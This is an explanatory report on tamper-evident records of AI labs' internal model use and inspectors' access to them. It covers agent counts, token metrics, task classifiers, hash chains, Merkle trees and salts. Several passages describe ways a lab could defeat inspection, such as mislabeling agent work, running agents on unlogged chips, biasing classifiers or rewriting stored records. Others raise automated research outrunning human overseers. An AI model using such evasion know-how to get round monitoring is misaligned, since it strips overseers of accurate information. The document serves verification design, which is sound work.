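# Tamper-evident logs of AI labs' internal model use and inspectors' access to them

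## Why a rival state would want an AI lab's internal records

Internal deployment is an AI lab's use of its own models inside the company, including models it has not released. Labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sell access to their models, and their own staff also use them to write code, run experiments and help build the next model. If models came to do most of the work of building their successors by themselves, AI might start improving much faster than it does now, and other governments would want to know. Several researchers have therefore proposed letting foreign or international inspectors read a lab's records of how it uses its own models. The records would need to be tamper-evident, meaning that inspectors could detect whether the lab had later changed them, even if nothing prevented it from doing so.

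The problem is that the lab runs the machines that write the records. Technical papers call the lab, together with the state behind it, the "prover", and whoever does the checking the "verifier". "Inspected party" and "inspector" are plainer names for these roles.

### What a lab already records

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units about as long as a short word or part of one. A chatbot stops after answering a question, but an agent works through a task with tools, sometimes for hours, running programs and using the results to choose the next step. Each running copy of a model working this way is an agent instance. An instance can start more copies and give each a piece of the task. Those copies also count as instances, so one engineer's request can produce dozens.

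Suppose an engineer asks an agent to test whether a change to the training method makes a small model learn faster. The work leaves records in at least four places. A usage meter counts the tokens the agent reads and writes, and links them to a model and an account. A transcript contains the text itself, including the instructions, the commands the agent ran and their output. To train the small model, the agent submits a job to the scheduler, the program that allocates the lab's chips, which records who submitted the job, how many chips it got and for how long. If the change works, the agent saves the new code in a repository, which keeps every version with a name and a time.

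Each record reveals little on its own. The meter counts a million tokens used for training research the same way as a million used for payroll software. The job name in the scheduler may have been made up in a hurry. The repository keeps the attempt that worked but often not the ones that failed. Only the transcript shows what the agent was trying to do, and because it contains the research, it is also the record a lab would least want a foreigner to read.

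Much of the raw material already exists. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest commentary, adds that most AI companies record their employees' screens and keystrokes, partly to produce training data. But labs built these systems to find bugs, divide up scarce chips and track costs, for colleagues who had little reason to lie to one another. If an administrator deletes last year's transcripts to free up disk space, an inspector who arrives later cannot tell this routine maintenance from a cover-up.

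### Why outsiders cannot see automated research

Most early work on checking AI agreements dealt with measurable quantities. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) discuss what one state can learn about another without its permission: satellites can detect a data center's cooling equipment and heat, customs records can show a surge in chip imports, and power consumption gives a rough estimate of how much computing a site does. They caution that these power measurements may catch only large violations.

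Even an exact power reading would not reveal automated research. A chip that answers customers' questions and a chip that runs an agent working on a new training algorithm are both doing inference, the ordinary running of a finished model. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher and Thiergart (2024) say it would likely be difficult to classify what chips are doing from signals such as power draw when a well-resourced state is trying to hide it. Temporary access to the code might make it feasible. They were mainly concerned with detecting large training runs, and telling one kind of inference from another should be harder.

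A rival state learns only a little from watching a lab's products, since the lab can use a model internally before selling it, or never sell it. According to Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, people outside the leading companies poorly understand what drives AI progress, and much of the best information about the automation of AI research stays inside those companies. One of the recommendations from the think tank IFP is that US intelligence agencies should get better at collecting and analyzing information on foreign AI development. If a state can't get access to a lab's records, spying is the obvious substitute.

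AI Frontiers gives two reasons why a state might go further and act on what it suspects. The first is that if AI systems design better AI systems, which then design better ones again (an "intelligence explosion"), the process may outrun its human overseers, and a loss of control would hurt other countries whoever caused it. The second is fear that the winner of the AI race will gain military dominance, which could set off rounds of retaliatory sabotage. The commentary lists some of what a state could do without anyone's consent: tighten export controls, sabotage key chip suppliers, slip poisoned data into a rival's training run, or attack the rival's chips in the manner of Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges.

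All of these decisions depend on what the rival believes about the lab. A state that wrongly suspects runaway automation might sabotage a lab that was keeping to an agreed limit, while one that wrongly feels safe would not act until it was too late. Good records could correct either mistake, but they could also make things worse. An accurate log of ten thousand agents working on training algorithms would give a hawkish government the evidence it wants. Logs can reassure a rival only if there is a limit and the lab is keeping to it.

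### How the proposals developed

Logs were at first a minor addition to proposals for counting chips. Wasil and colleagues list ten methods for detecting two violations: oversized data centers and unauthorized training runs, such as those above a set number of FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps in a computation). They say in a note that inspectors visiting a data center could probably detect an unauthorized training run only if the chips kept some form of activity log. Another of the ten methods is to inspect the AI developer itself through interviews, audits of documents and training transcripts, and perhaps a review of code.

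Scher and Thiergart describe how an inspector could use a log to check whether a site has complied with a limit, a method they call "compute accounting". The data center keeps a registry of what its chips did. The inspector verifies entries, for example by rerunning some of the declared work in a data center that both sides trust, and then adds up the chip-hours that remain unexplained. If there are too few for a forbidden training run, the site passes. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips, or 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and the inspector verifies 7 million of them. The remaining 200,000 are far too few to train a leading model from scratch but plenty for running research agents, so this method may work for a training limit but be useless for a limit on automated research.

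In the same report, Scher and Thiergart chose large training runs partly as a proxy for risk, and they accept that later agreements may have to deal with inference. They consider monitoring every running copy of a model critical to many policy goals but hard to do, because the inspector has to know about all of the inference. They suggest using strong security to keep a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from leaving a data center, and then watching that data center closely.

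A year later MIRI published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict dangerous AI research as well as the scale of training. Verification is a key part of the deal because the parties do not trust each other. The draft uses FLOP thresholds and chip tracking for training, but research has no comparable natural unit, so somebody has to decide what to count.

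Employees of the leading AI companies took up the idea on 28 July 2026, when they published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The blogger thezvi reprinted the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and counted 1,224 signatures a day later, including those of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Both companies endorsed the statement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

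The signatories asked for preparation and did not call for a slowdown now. Their text does not mention logs, but one signatory, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, came close in a comment that thezvi quotes. He asked for more openness at home about frontier training, internal deployment and the pace of progress, and for the ability to coordinate verifiably with other countries.

On 5 August, a week after the statement, AI Frontiers published the proposal for whole-lab inspection, which would place American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's AI companies with read-only access to their systems. Records of internal use are central to the proposal. Inspectors would pick out the jobs that use the most computing power and check whether those jobs serve research into stronger models. They could also limit how long agents may work unattended and monitor how much computing power goes to internal inference.

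The proposal contradicts an important claim in the July statement, that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to set a common pace. The commentary argues, in effect, that cheat-proof technology is unnecessary because inspectors who can read the worklogs and are present alongside the staff would catch most violations. It concedes that a determined state could defeat remote monitoring by faking workloads or extracting secret keys from chips. But the problem is broader than the commentary acknowledges, because read-only access keeps inspectors from changing a log but doesn't stop the lab from writing false entries or removing records before the inspectors arrive. The proposal's optimism depends on the inspectors' presence making up for this, which is an open question.

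### Where the United States and China stand in December 2026

The United States and China have agreed to discuss AI and report AI incidents to each other, but they have not agreed to any inspections. They held a first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of their trade consultations, according to a Chinese commerce ministry announcement reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month President Xi Jinping visited the White House, and both sides published nearly matching texts, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. (The American text has "super intelligence" where the Chinese has "AI", because President Donald Trump prefers that term.) The two governments set up a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents, but neither quoted passage mentions verification.

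A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, asked whether the dialogue with Washington would be enough to govern AI globally, said that China wants the United Nations to be the main channel and is willing to keep talking to the United States (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the two countries expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026), which covers the speech, also reports that Trump was reluctant in September to add new guardrails for fear of losing the American lead.

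Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent announced afterward that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He did not say how either side would check that the other complied. The same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. The leaders are due to meet next in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

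An incident channel carries only what the sender decides to report. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that, as of mid-November, public statements had not settled who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Sharing test methods may help each country judge its own models, but it doesn't show either country what the other's labs do with theirs.

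### Four questions to ask of a log

An inspector with access to a lab's log might open it in June and find an entry showing that, on 3 March, one agent instance ran for six hours, processed 40 million tokens and worked on customer-service software.

This entry in the lab's log gives a running time, a token count, and a purpose, which may be only a label somebody typed. It does not record whether the instance started other copies, so even if the entry is accurate, an inspector cannot use it to check an agreed limit on the number of copies.

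Two standard cryptographic tools can help inspectors check whether anyone has altered a log. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from data. Changing a single character of the data changes the hash, and nobody can practically work back from the hash to the data. A lab could give inspectors a hash of its log in March and keep the log to itself. When the lab produces the log in June, the inspectors could recompute the hash and see whether it matches. A digital signature is a value that someone computes from data with a secret key, and that anyone can check with a matching public key. It shows that a holder of the secret key signed exactly those data.

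A log entry may have been false when the lab wrote it. For example, the lab may have labeled an agent's six hours of work on a training algorithm as customer service. The entry's hash would still match at a later check and its signature would still be valid, because neither shows whether the entry was true.

A log could be incomplete even if every entry in it were informative, unaltered and true. For example, the lab could log every session on its main cluster but run its research agents on chips it rents elsewhere, without logging them.

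## Choosing what to record

The 3 March entry recorded a running time, a token count and a purpose. The right things to record depend on which rule the inspectors want to check. For example, a log of every token a lab's staff use could still leave an inspector unable to tell whether any agent had worked alone for longer than a treaty allows.

### Rules and the fields they need

No government has agreed to a limit on automated research, but researchers have suggested several. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes a 2024 statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, under which no AI system could copy or improve itself unless a human explicitly approved and helped. It also cites Lifland and colleagues (2026), who proposed capping the computing power used for capabilities research (work on making models more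 able) and making labs wait before using a new model for AI research. An agreement with whole-lab inspection could also limit how long AI systems run unattended and perhaps cap internal inference, since inspectors would monitor it. It could also reserve AI research for a list of approved models.

A field is one item in a log entry, such as a start time. Each rule needs different fields, and for every rule there is something those fields cannot show.

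| Rule | Fields the log needs | What those fields cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| No autonomous AI research | Task category; time and type of each human intervention; which instance or person started the work | Whether the person who approved the work understood it |
| Cap on internal inference | Input, output and cached tokens for each model, or chip-hours; total computing power | What the inference was for |
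| Limit on unsupervised running time | Start and stop times; time of each human message; parent instance | Whether the person read anything before replying; whether a chain of short runs was really one long one |
| List of approved models | Exact model version for every request | Whether better tools have made an approved model far more capable |
| Delay before a new model may do AI research | Model version; date training ended; date of first research use; task category | Whether a "new" model is only a small update; whether its output helped to train an older, approved model |

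A cap on tokens is the easiest of these to check but probably the least relevant to the actual worry, since a lab could stay under it while a small group of agents redesigned its training methods. A ban on autonomous research addresses the worry directly, but someone has to judge whether each log entry counts as research and whether it counts as autonomous. This trade-off may be unavoidable. Bodkin and colleagues describe a survey of 25 AI researchers in which respondents doubted that anyone could define effective red lines for automated research. One respondent thought that the more concrete a line became, the less it had to do with the danger of an intelligence explosion.

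### Counting agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) gives real figures for trying out the definitions. By mid-August, the company's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time by one agent instance. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than humans worked.

Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers, and each one's agents run for a combined 3.1 eight-hour workdays per day. That totals 24,800 hours a day. If the agents run only during the staff's eight-hour workday, an average of 3,100 run at once. If the same work is spread evenly around the clock, the average is about 1,033. A limit of 2,000 simultaneous agents would therefore rule out the first schedule but allow the second, though the amount of work is the same. A lab on the first schedule could comply by queuing jobs to run overnight.

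The peak can differ even more. If the lab ran 10,000 agents for one hour and far fewer for the rest of the day, the 24-hour average could still be 1,033. A rule against very large teams of agents therefore has to specify the peak, and a cap on the amount of work has to specify agent-hours. If a treaty refers only to the "number of agents", each side can pick the count that suits it.

Whoever chooses what to record also has to decide when two agents count as simultaneous. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study of how people use OpenAI's coding agent Codex, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) counted agents as simultaneous if they worked in different threads and overlapped for more than 30 seconds. They then took each user's highest count in a week. In one week of June 2026, 28.6% of Codex users at OpenAI had five or more agents running at once at some point, and 10.7% never had more than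 one. An inspector couldn't add up these individual peaks to get the lab's peak, because users may have peaked at different times.

The count also depends on whether it includes subagents, the copies that an agent starts itself. OpenAI says that its September counts of simultaneous agents include subagents. It does not say this about the 3.1 figure, although eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* repeats the interpretation that the figure includes them.

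Running time needs just as careful a definition. Johnston and colleagues add up the time that an agent spends producing responses and count any pause of up to 30 minutes as running time. They drop longer pauses, which usually mean that the agent is waiting for a person. Under this rule, an agent that starts a training job and checks on it every 20 minutes runs all night, and one that checks every 40 minutes hardly runs at all. They also leave out non-interactive work, such as agents that a batch script launches. That makes sense in a study of how employees use a tool, but a rival state would care most about exactly those runs. (OpenAI did not state whether the 3.1 figure follows the same rules.)

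The ratio's human count is also loosely defined. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organization as a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. If a lab dismissed half of these people and kept all its agents running, the ratio would rise from 3.1 to 6.2 with no increase in automated work. If it moved a few hundred engineers into the research organization, the ratio would fall. A limit should therefore apply to total agent-hours, with headcount recorded in a separate field.

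OpenAI acknowledges that its measures cover most but not all agent use, because the tools change so quickly, and it gives no percentage. If coverage were 90%, the lab in the example would have about 2,760 unrecorded agent-hours a day, enough for 115 agents running around the clock. That gap is tolerable to the public in a company's progress report, but a treaty log with the same gap could miss an entire research program.

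### Counting tokens, and why not dollars

Agent-hours also depend on how fast the models run. If the lab installs faster chips and its models write twice as fast, the same work takes half as many agent-hours. Counting tokens avoids this problem, provided that the log separates three kinds of token.

Output tokens are the text the model writes, including any reasoning that precedes its answer. Input tokens are the text it reads, such as instructions, files and the results of commands. An agent usually rereads the whole conversation before each step, so the lab's servers save and reuse their earlier calculations. Cached tokens are the input tokens whose calculations the servers can reuse, and they take much less computing.

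Suppose an agent takes 100 steps, and each step adds 1,000 tokens to the conversation, half of them written by the model. The model writes 50,000 tokens in total. It reads 1,000 tokens at the first step, 2,000 at the second and 100,000 at the last, for a total of 5.05 million, of which 4.95 million can come from the cache. A lab could honestly report this session as 50,000 tokens if it counts only what the model writes, or as 5.1 million if it also counts everything the model reads.

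Johnston and colleagues count output tokens, which at least excludes the rereading. But an agent that watches a training run may read vast amounts of data and write only a few words when something goes wrong, so counting only output makes its work look trivial. A log should record all three numbers.

OpenAI instead expressed its researchers' use in dollars, at the prices outside developers pay to use its API (application programming interface). By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a top figure of $23,000 a day from OpenAI's November update.

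Dollars are a poor unit for a treaty, though they are convenient for comparing agents with salaries. At invented prices of $10 per million output tokens, $2 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million cached tokens, the 100-step session above costs $1.69 with caching and $10.60 without it, although the agent does the same work. At these prices, $600 buys 60 million output tokens or 3 billion cached ones. The lab also sets the prices, so if it halved them while its staff doubled their use, its reported spending would stay the same.

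An inspector learns even less from a median, because a few people do much of the spending. In a lab of 1,000 researchers with OpenAI's distribution, multiplying the median by the headcount gives $600,000 a day. But the top 100 researchers must use at least $700,000 a day, and the 400 between them and the median at least another $240,000. The true total could be several times higher than this combined minimum of $940,000, and the published figures put no upper limit on it.

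Any fixed cap would also soon be out of date. *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* (Emberson) bases its estimate on researchers' usage, valued at API prices. If use kept doubling every month during six months of negotiations, it would end at 64 times a cap set at the first day's level. The negotiators would have to force a drastic cut in use, choose a much higher cap in advance, or write a formula for the cap into the treaty.

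### Models, people and computing power

Labs often change a model's weights while keeping its name, and they run internal versions that have no public name, so a name is not enough to identify a model. To support a list of approved models, the log could record a hash of the exact weights that answered each request, along with the date training ended. The parties would still have to agree on when an updated model counts as a new one. If every update restarts a 90-day delay, a lab could never use a model that it improves weekly, but if no update does, the lab can avoid the delay by keeping the old name. Restricting one model may also just move the work to others, as happened with some of OpenAI's computing power in August 2026.

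Human interventions are harder to define, because the term covers both a careful correction and a click on "continue". OpenAI reported in September that, over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks in its four-to-eight-hour band had needed at least one intervention. OpenAI published newer figures on 18 November. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed 35% of tasks in that band without human help in October, up from 13% in March. For tasks of two to four hours, the share rose from 23% to 46%.

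Those hours are estimates of how long a person would need for the task. An agent may finish a four-hour task in ten minutes, or spend two days on it because a training job is slow, so the estimates cannot show whether a lab kept to a limit on unsupervised running time. To check that, an inspector would need a log of when each human message was sent, and would look at the longest gap between messages. Even this would not prove that anyone was supervising the agent, since under a four-hour limit someone could send a message every three hours and fifty minutes without reading anything.

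A related criticism from Bodkin and colleagues is that OpenAI's intervention rate doesn't distinguish a researcher who understands the agent's code from one who reacts only when the output looks wrong. They propose that independent auditors question the people responsible for a piece of research, who would have to explain it without AI help. If they couldn't, development of that piece would stop until they could. No log field could replace such an interview, but the log could help auditors choose which work to ask about.

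Share of compute is the fraction of a lab's computing power that goes to a given use. The log also needs to record total compute, because a lab that doubles its chips can double its internal inference without changing the share. Training and inference also overlap. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a model writes large amounts of text and learns from the results. Writing the text is inference, but the lab can reasonably count all of it as training. Unless a cap on internal inference specifies how to count this work, a lab could exclude a very large amount of inference from the cap.

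### Labeling the work

None of these counts shows what the agents were doing. For that, OpenAI used a list of research tasks from Epoch AI, an organization that tracks trends in AI. The list comes from *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which is named after a US database that describes about 1,000 jobs. It groups more than sixty tasks into six phases of AI research and development: deciding what to work on, designing ideas and specifications, building code and datasets, running training and other systems, analyzing results, and communicating them. Epoch AI suggested that researchers could use the list to classify a lab's internal usage logs.

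When OpenAI sorted its coding-agent tokens by research activity, every category had grown between January and August. Research and infrastructure code, already the largest category in January, grew further, and technical help and the monitoring of runs also increased notably. High-level planning remained a very small share of output tokens. Planning takes few words, so this small share might give a rival only limited reassurance that people still chose the direction of research. An agent can decide in one sentence which of fifty experiments to scale up, then write 100,000 tokens of code to carry out the decision.

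Epoch AI also rates each task from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. At level 4, which it calls "leads", AI completes most of the task from a high-level request while a human supervises and approves the output. At level 5, AI works with little or no human involvement. Bodkin and colleagues report that Anthropic used this scale to rate 26% of its research and development work at level 4 as of August 2026. A ban on autonomous research could in principle forbid level 5, but Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective. Bodkin and colleagues also note that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed a threshold at which its measurements would trigger a limit. Epoch AI warns that future AI might make progress in ways that look nothing like human research, which a list of human tasks would miss completely.

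The engineer who starts an agent could label its task, but the label may be careless or false. The usual alternative is a classifier, an AI model that reads requests or transcripts and assigns each one a category. Johnston and colleagues used one to sort Codex requests, so no researcher had to read the messages. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests using one classifier to tag the jobs that staff submit to a computing cluster and another to tag agent and chat logs.

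Even a good classifier makes many mistakes when it looks for something rare. If 2% of a million logged tasks are forbidden research, a classifier that catches 90% of the forbidden tasks finds 18,000 and misses 2,000. If it also wrongly flags 2% of the permitted tasks, it raises 19,600 false alarms, so more than half of the flagged tasks are permitted. To tell the false alarms from the forbidden tasks, the inspectors would have to read a sample of the closely guarded transcripts.

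If the lab chose the classifier and wrote its instructions, it could also misclassify tasks on purpose. A slightly narrower definition of "research" would move thousands of tasks into another category. The parties would need to agree on the exact model and instructions, and the lab would need to keep the transcripts so that inspectors could run a different classifier later.

A label can accurately describe a request but not the work that follows. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to find out why a model stops improving halfway through training. "Debugging" is a fair label for the request. The agent finds that one of the algorithm's settings is badly chosen, tries thirty alternatives and discovers one that trains the model with a third less computing power. The work has become capability research, although the request has not changed. The classifier used by Johnston and colleagues categorizes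 each request by the outcome the user asked for, so work that changes in this way would keep its original label.

Epoch AI's categories have the same weakness, because they describe activities but not their purpose. Keeping a customer-facing service online and monitoring the next model's training both fall under "run". A log could add a second field for the system that the work changes. Better still, it could record facts that need less judgment, such as which code repositories the agent altered, which training jobs it launched and how many chips they used. Inspectors could then distinguish work on payroll software from work on an unreleased model's training code, even if both were labelled "debugging".

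### What aggregates can and cannot reveal

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research and rate how sensitive each would be for a company to share. Five of the metrics are closely related to internal model use.

| Metric | What the lab would report | Why a change is ambiguous | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution of compute | Computing power for each stage of training, experiments, evaluation, internal inference and customers | Efficiency gains and customer demand also shift it | High |
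| Capital share | Computing costs as a percentage of all research and development spending | Chip prices and larger training runs also raise it | Moderate |
| AI permission lists | Actions that AI systems may take, and the human approval each requires | Staff may not follow the written rules | Moderate to high |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Survey answers on AI's part in decisions such as launching a training run | Answers are subjective, and staff may understate AI's role | High |
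| Researcher time | Hours spent on different activities, including directing AI and checking its work | Company priorities may have changed | Low to moderate |

The first is the closest to a usage log. Chan and colleagues would compare internal inference with the computing power used to serve customers, because company growth raises both, while automation should mostly raise internal use. The other four come from accounts, policies, surveys and time-tracking software. They are a useful cross-check because a lab trying to hide automation would have to keep its false figures consistent across several departments.

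Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting for some of the sensitive metrics, perhaps as industry-wide totals. They have a strong case for limiting disclosure. A detailed breakdown of computing power shows competitors how productive a lab's research is, and a detailed permission list may show a hacker where nobody is checking. The danger is greater when the reader is a rival state, because an inspection meant to slow a race could reveal methods that would speed it up. Labs and their governments would probably refuse a treaty that demanded full transcripts, leaving inspectors with nothing.

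But totals can hide exactly what a rival fears. In the lab with 24,800 agent-hours a day, 42 agents working around the clock on the next model's training algorithm would use about 1,000 of them, or 4%, which could be lost in ordinary daily variation. An industry-wide total reveals even less. If five labs of equal size report together and one triples its use, the total rises by only 40%, and outsiders can't tell which lab caused the increase.

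Chan and colleagues also describe how even accurate totals could be misleading. AI might automate nearly all of a lab's research while one task that only people can do, such as choosing the overall direction, still limits the pace of progress. Automating that last task could speed up progress dramatically but barely change the metrics.

How much detail inspectors need depends on the rule. For a cap on internal inference, a few totals are enough if inspectors have reason to believe them. For a ban on autonomous research, totals are nearly useless, because a violation may be small and its importance depends on what the agents did. A limit on running time requires an intermediate amount of detail, since inspectors need the time of each human message but not its content.

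The lab can record far more than it discloses. An entry might include the identity of the instance and its parent, start and stop times, a hash of the model's weights, the three token counts, the time of each human message, and the repositories and jobs that the agent touched, with the transcript stored separately. Inspectors could routinely receive monthly totals and ask for individual entries only when something needed explaining. A lab that keeps only the totals can't offer this, because nobody can reconstruct what each of the 42 agents did from a monthly total.

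## Making the record hard to alter afterward

If inspectors receive monthly totals and ask for individual entries only when something looks odd, those entries may sit on the lab's own disks for months before an outsider reads them. The lab therefore has to publish a cryptographic commitment to the entries early on. This is a value that doesn't reveal the entries but lets others check, when the lab discloses them later, that they haven't changed since the commitment was made.

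The simplest commitment is a single hash. Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, suggested using hashes in arms control. Inspectors would examine the software of a system such as a military drone once and keep a hash of it, which they could later use to check whether anyone had changed the software. This suits software that may stay the same for months, but a usage log grows every second, so the hash of the whole log would change with every new entry. Inspectors couldn't tell from the new hash whether the lab had added an entry or rewritten an old one.

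### A chain of hashes

Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, took the laboratory notebook as their model. Its numbered pages are sewn in, so an inventor can't add or remove one without leaving traces. A digital file has no binding, so they used hashes to tie each entry to the one before it. In simplified form, the rule is:

new chain value = hash(previous chain value, new record)

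Suppose the 3 March entry is record 500. Chain value 500 depends on that record and on chain value 499, which depends on record 499 and chain value 498, and so on back to the start. If someone at the lab later changes the token count in record 500 from 40 million to 4 million, chain value 500 and every value after it will change.

The lab can still alter an entry undetected if nobody else has a copy of the old hash values. It can recalculate the rest of the chain on an ordinary computer, and the new chain will look as consistent as the old one. Haber and Stornetta therefore spread the values among the customers of a time-stamping service, so that a skeptic could check with one customer after another. The company Surety has used their ideas since 1995. Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020) includes photographs from 2018 of Haber with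 Surety's latest hash circled in the *New York Times*. Surety would have to replace every copy of the newspaper to hide a change to its earlier records.

Haber and Stornetta also described something close to an AI lab's usage log. A company would hash each document it produced in a day, add the hash to a daily log and time-stamp only the log. Anyone checking later could tell whether a document had been changed or destroyed.

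Checking a chain, however, takes a lot of computation and data transfer. An inspector who holds only the latest value and wants to check record 500 must redo every step from 500 onward. According to Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, looking up a random event in a chain of 80 million requires sending 40 million hashes on average, or about 800 megabytes.

### A tree over eight records

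A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, makes checking much cheaper by combining hashes in pairs. This is the tree for eight records, R1 to R8:

```
                      TOP
                 /           \
         H1234                   H5678
        /     \                 /     \
    H12         H34         H56         H78
   /   \       /   \       /   \       /   \
  H1    H2    H3    H4    H5    H6    H7    H8
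  |     |     |     |     |     |     |     |
  R1    R2    R3    R4    R5    R6    R7    R8
```

The lab hashes each of eight records, R1 to R8, to get H1 to H8. It joins H1 and H2 and hashes the result to get H12, then does the same with the other pairs. Pairing and hashing those four results gives H1234 and H5678, and hashing these two together gives the top value. The tree has 15 hashes. The top value depends on all eight records, so changing R3, for example, would change H3, H34, H1234 and the top value.

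The best-known system built this way is Certificate Transparency. A website proves its identity to a browser with a certificate, and a certificate issued to the wrong person could let that person impersonate a bank. Public logs of certificates let the bank notice a certificate wrongly issued in its name. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, an experimental specification from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, gives the exact rules for the tree. It requires the log to put a 0 in front of a record before hashing it and a 1 in front of a pair of hashes before hashing them. Without these markers, a lab could present H3 and H4, joined together, as a single record, because the hash of that record would be H34.

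### Proving that a record is in the tree

Suppose an inspector holds the top value and asks for R3. The lab sends R3 along with three hashes: H4, H12 and H5678. The inspector then

1. hashes R3 to get H3;
2. hashes H3 with H4 to get H34;
3. hashes H12 with H34 to get H1234;
4. hashes H1234 with H5678 and compares the result with the top value.

If they match, R3 was in the tree when the lab calculated the top value. To pass off a different record as R3, the lab would have to find one that produces the same top value, which is practically impossible with a sound hash function.

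Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to a membership proof. A common hash is 32 bytes long, so even if a lab wrote 17 billion records a day, the proof would need 34 hashes, or about 1.1 kilobytes.

| Records in the log | Tree: hashes in a proof | Tree: size of proof | Chain: average size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 96 bytes | about 130 bytes |
| 17 billion (one day) | 34 | 1.1 kilobytes | 272 gigabytes |
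| 6.2 trillion (one year) | 43 | 1.4 kilobytes | 99 terabytes |

### Proving that today's tree extends yesterday's

An inspector who has yesterday's top value also wants to know that the lab has only added records since then. Suppose the log had six records yesterday and has eight today. Yesterday's top value was the hash of H1234 and H56, since H78 didn't exist yet. Today the lab sends the new top value along with H1234, H56 and H78.

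The inspector hashes H1234 with H56, which should give yesterday's top value. The inspector then hashes H56 with H78 to get H5678, and H1234 with H5678, which should give today's top value. If the lab changed R2 overnight, H1234 changed too. The old H1234 doesn't produce today's top value and the new one doesn't produce yesterday's, so the lab can't send values that pass both tests.

The IETF specification calls this a consistency proof. After a year of logging 17 billion records a day, the proof would contain at most 44 hashes.

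A consistency proof checks only the hashes. The lab could rewrite its stored copy of R2, leave the old H2 in the tree and pass the test, and the mismatch would appear only when someone asked for R2 and rehashed it. An inspector who checked 3,000 random records would have a 95% chance of finding at least one altered record if the lab had rewritten one in a thousand, but less than a one in 5,000 chance if it had rewritten only 1,000 of the day's 17 billion. The solution is to rehash every record. At 500 bytes per record, a day's log is 8.5 terabytes, and one processor core hashing a gigabyte per second would finish in under two and a half hours. Inspectors could do this on a machine inside the lab, so that the records never left the building.

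Crosby and Wallach also show how to store extra information in the tree, such as a flag for important events, by including it in the hashes. The same method could tie a lab's monthly totals to its individual entries. Every point in the tree would carry the number of tokens used by all the records below it, and the top would carry the total. A lower total reported by the lab would not match the value at the top. A record with a negative token count could hide real use by reducing the total, so inspectors would have to reject any negative number they saw. A proof for R3 would also show the token count of R4, so the lab might record sums only for batches of a thousand or more records.

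### Why records need a salt

The proof for R3 includes H4, the hash of R4, which the inspector didn't ask for. If R4 contains only one of 20 task categories, the inspector can hash all 20 and see which one matches, even though in theory nobody can work back from a hash to the data.

Adding more fields doesn't help much. With 20 categories, 10 models and a start time to the nearest minute, a given day has 288,000 possible records, and a laptop can try them all in less than a second.

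The standard remedy is a salt, a long random number that the lab adds to the record before hashing it. The lab keeps the salt secret until it reveals the record. An inspector would have to guess the salt as well as the record, and a 32-byte salt has more possible values than any computer could try. Each record needs its own salt, because if they all shared one, revealing a single record would let the inspector guess the others. The lab could also salt each field separately, which would let it show when someone sent an agent a message without showing which code the agent was changing.

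Certificate Transparency doesn't need salts because certificates are public. Crosby and Wallach leave secrecy to other tools, probably encryption. A lab that copied either design unchanged could leak much of its log even if it never handed over a record.

Salts do not hide how many records there are. If each request to a model produces one record, the size of the tree reveals how heavily the lab uses its models, and perhaps when a large project began. The lab could add dummy records to keep the number constant, but inspectors would then need a way to confirm that the dummies were not records of real requests.

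### How often to send the top value

In Certificate Transparency, the log's operator signs the top value together with the time and the number of records. A lab could send inspectors a signed message like this at fixed intervals. Each message is little more than 100 bytes, so sending one every ten minutes adds up to about 16 kilobytes a day.

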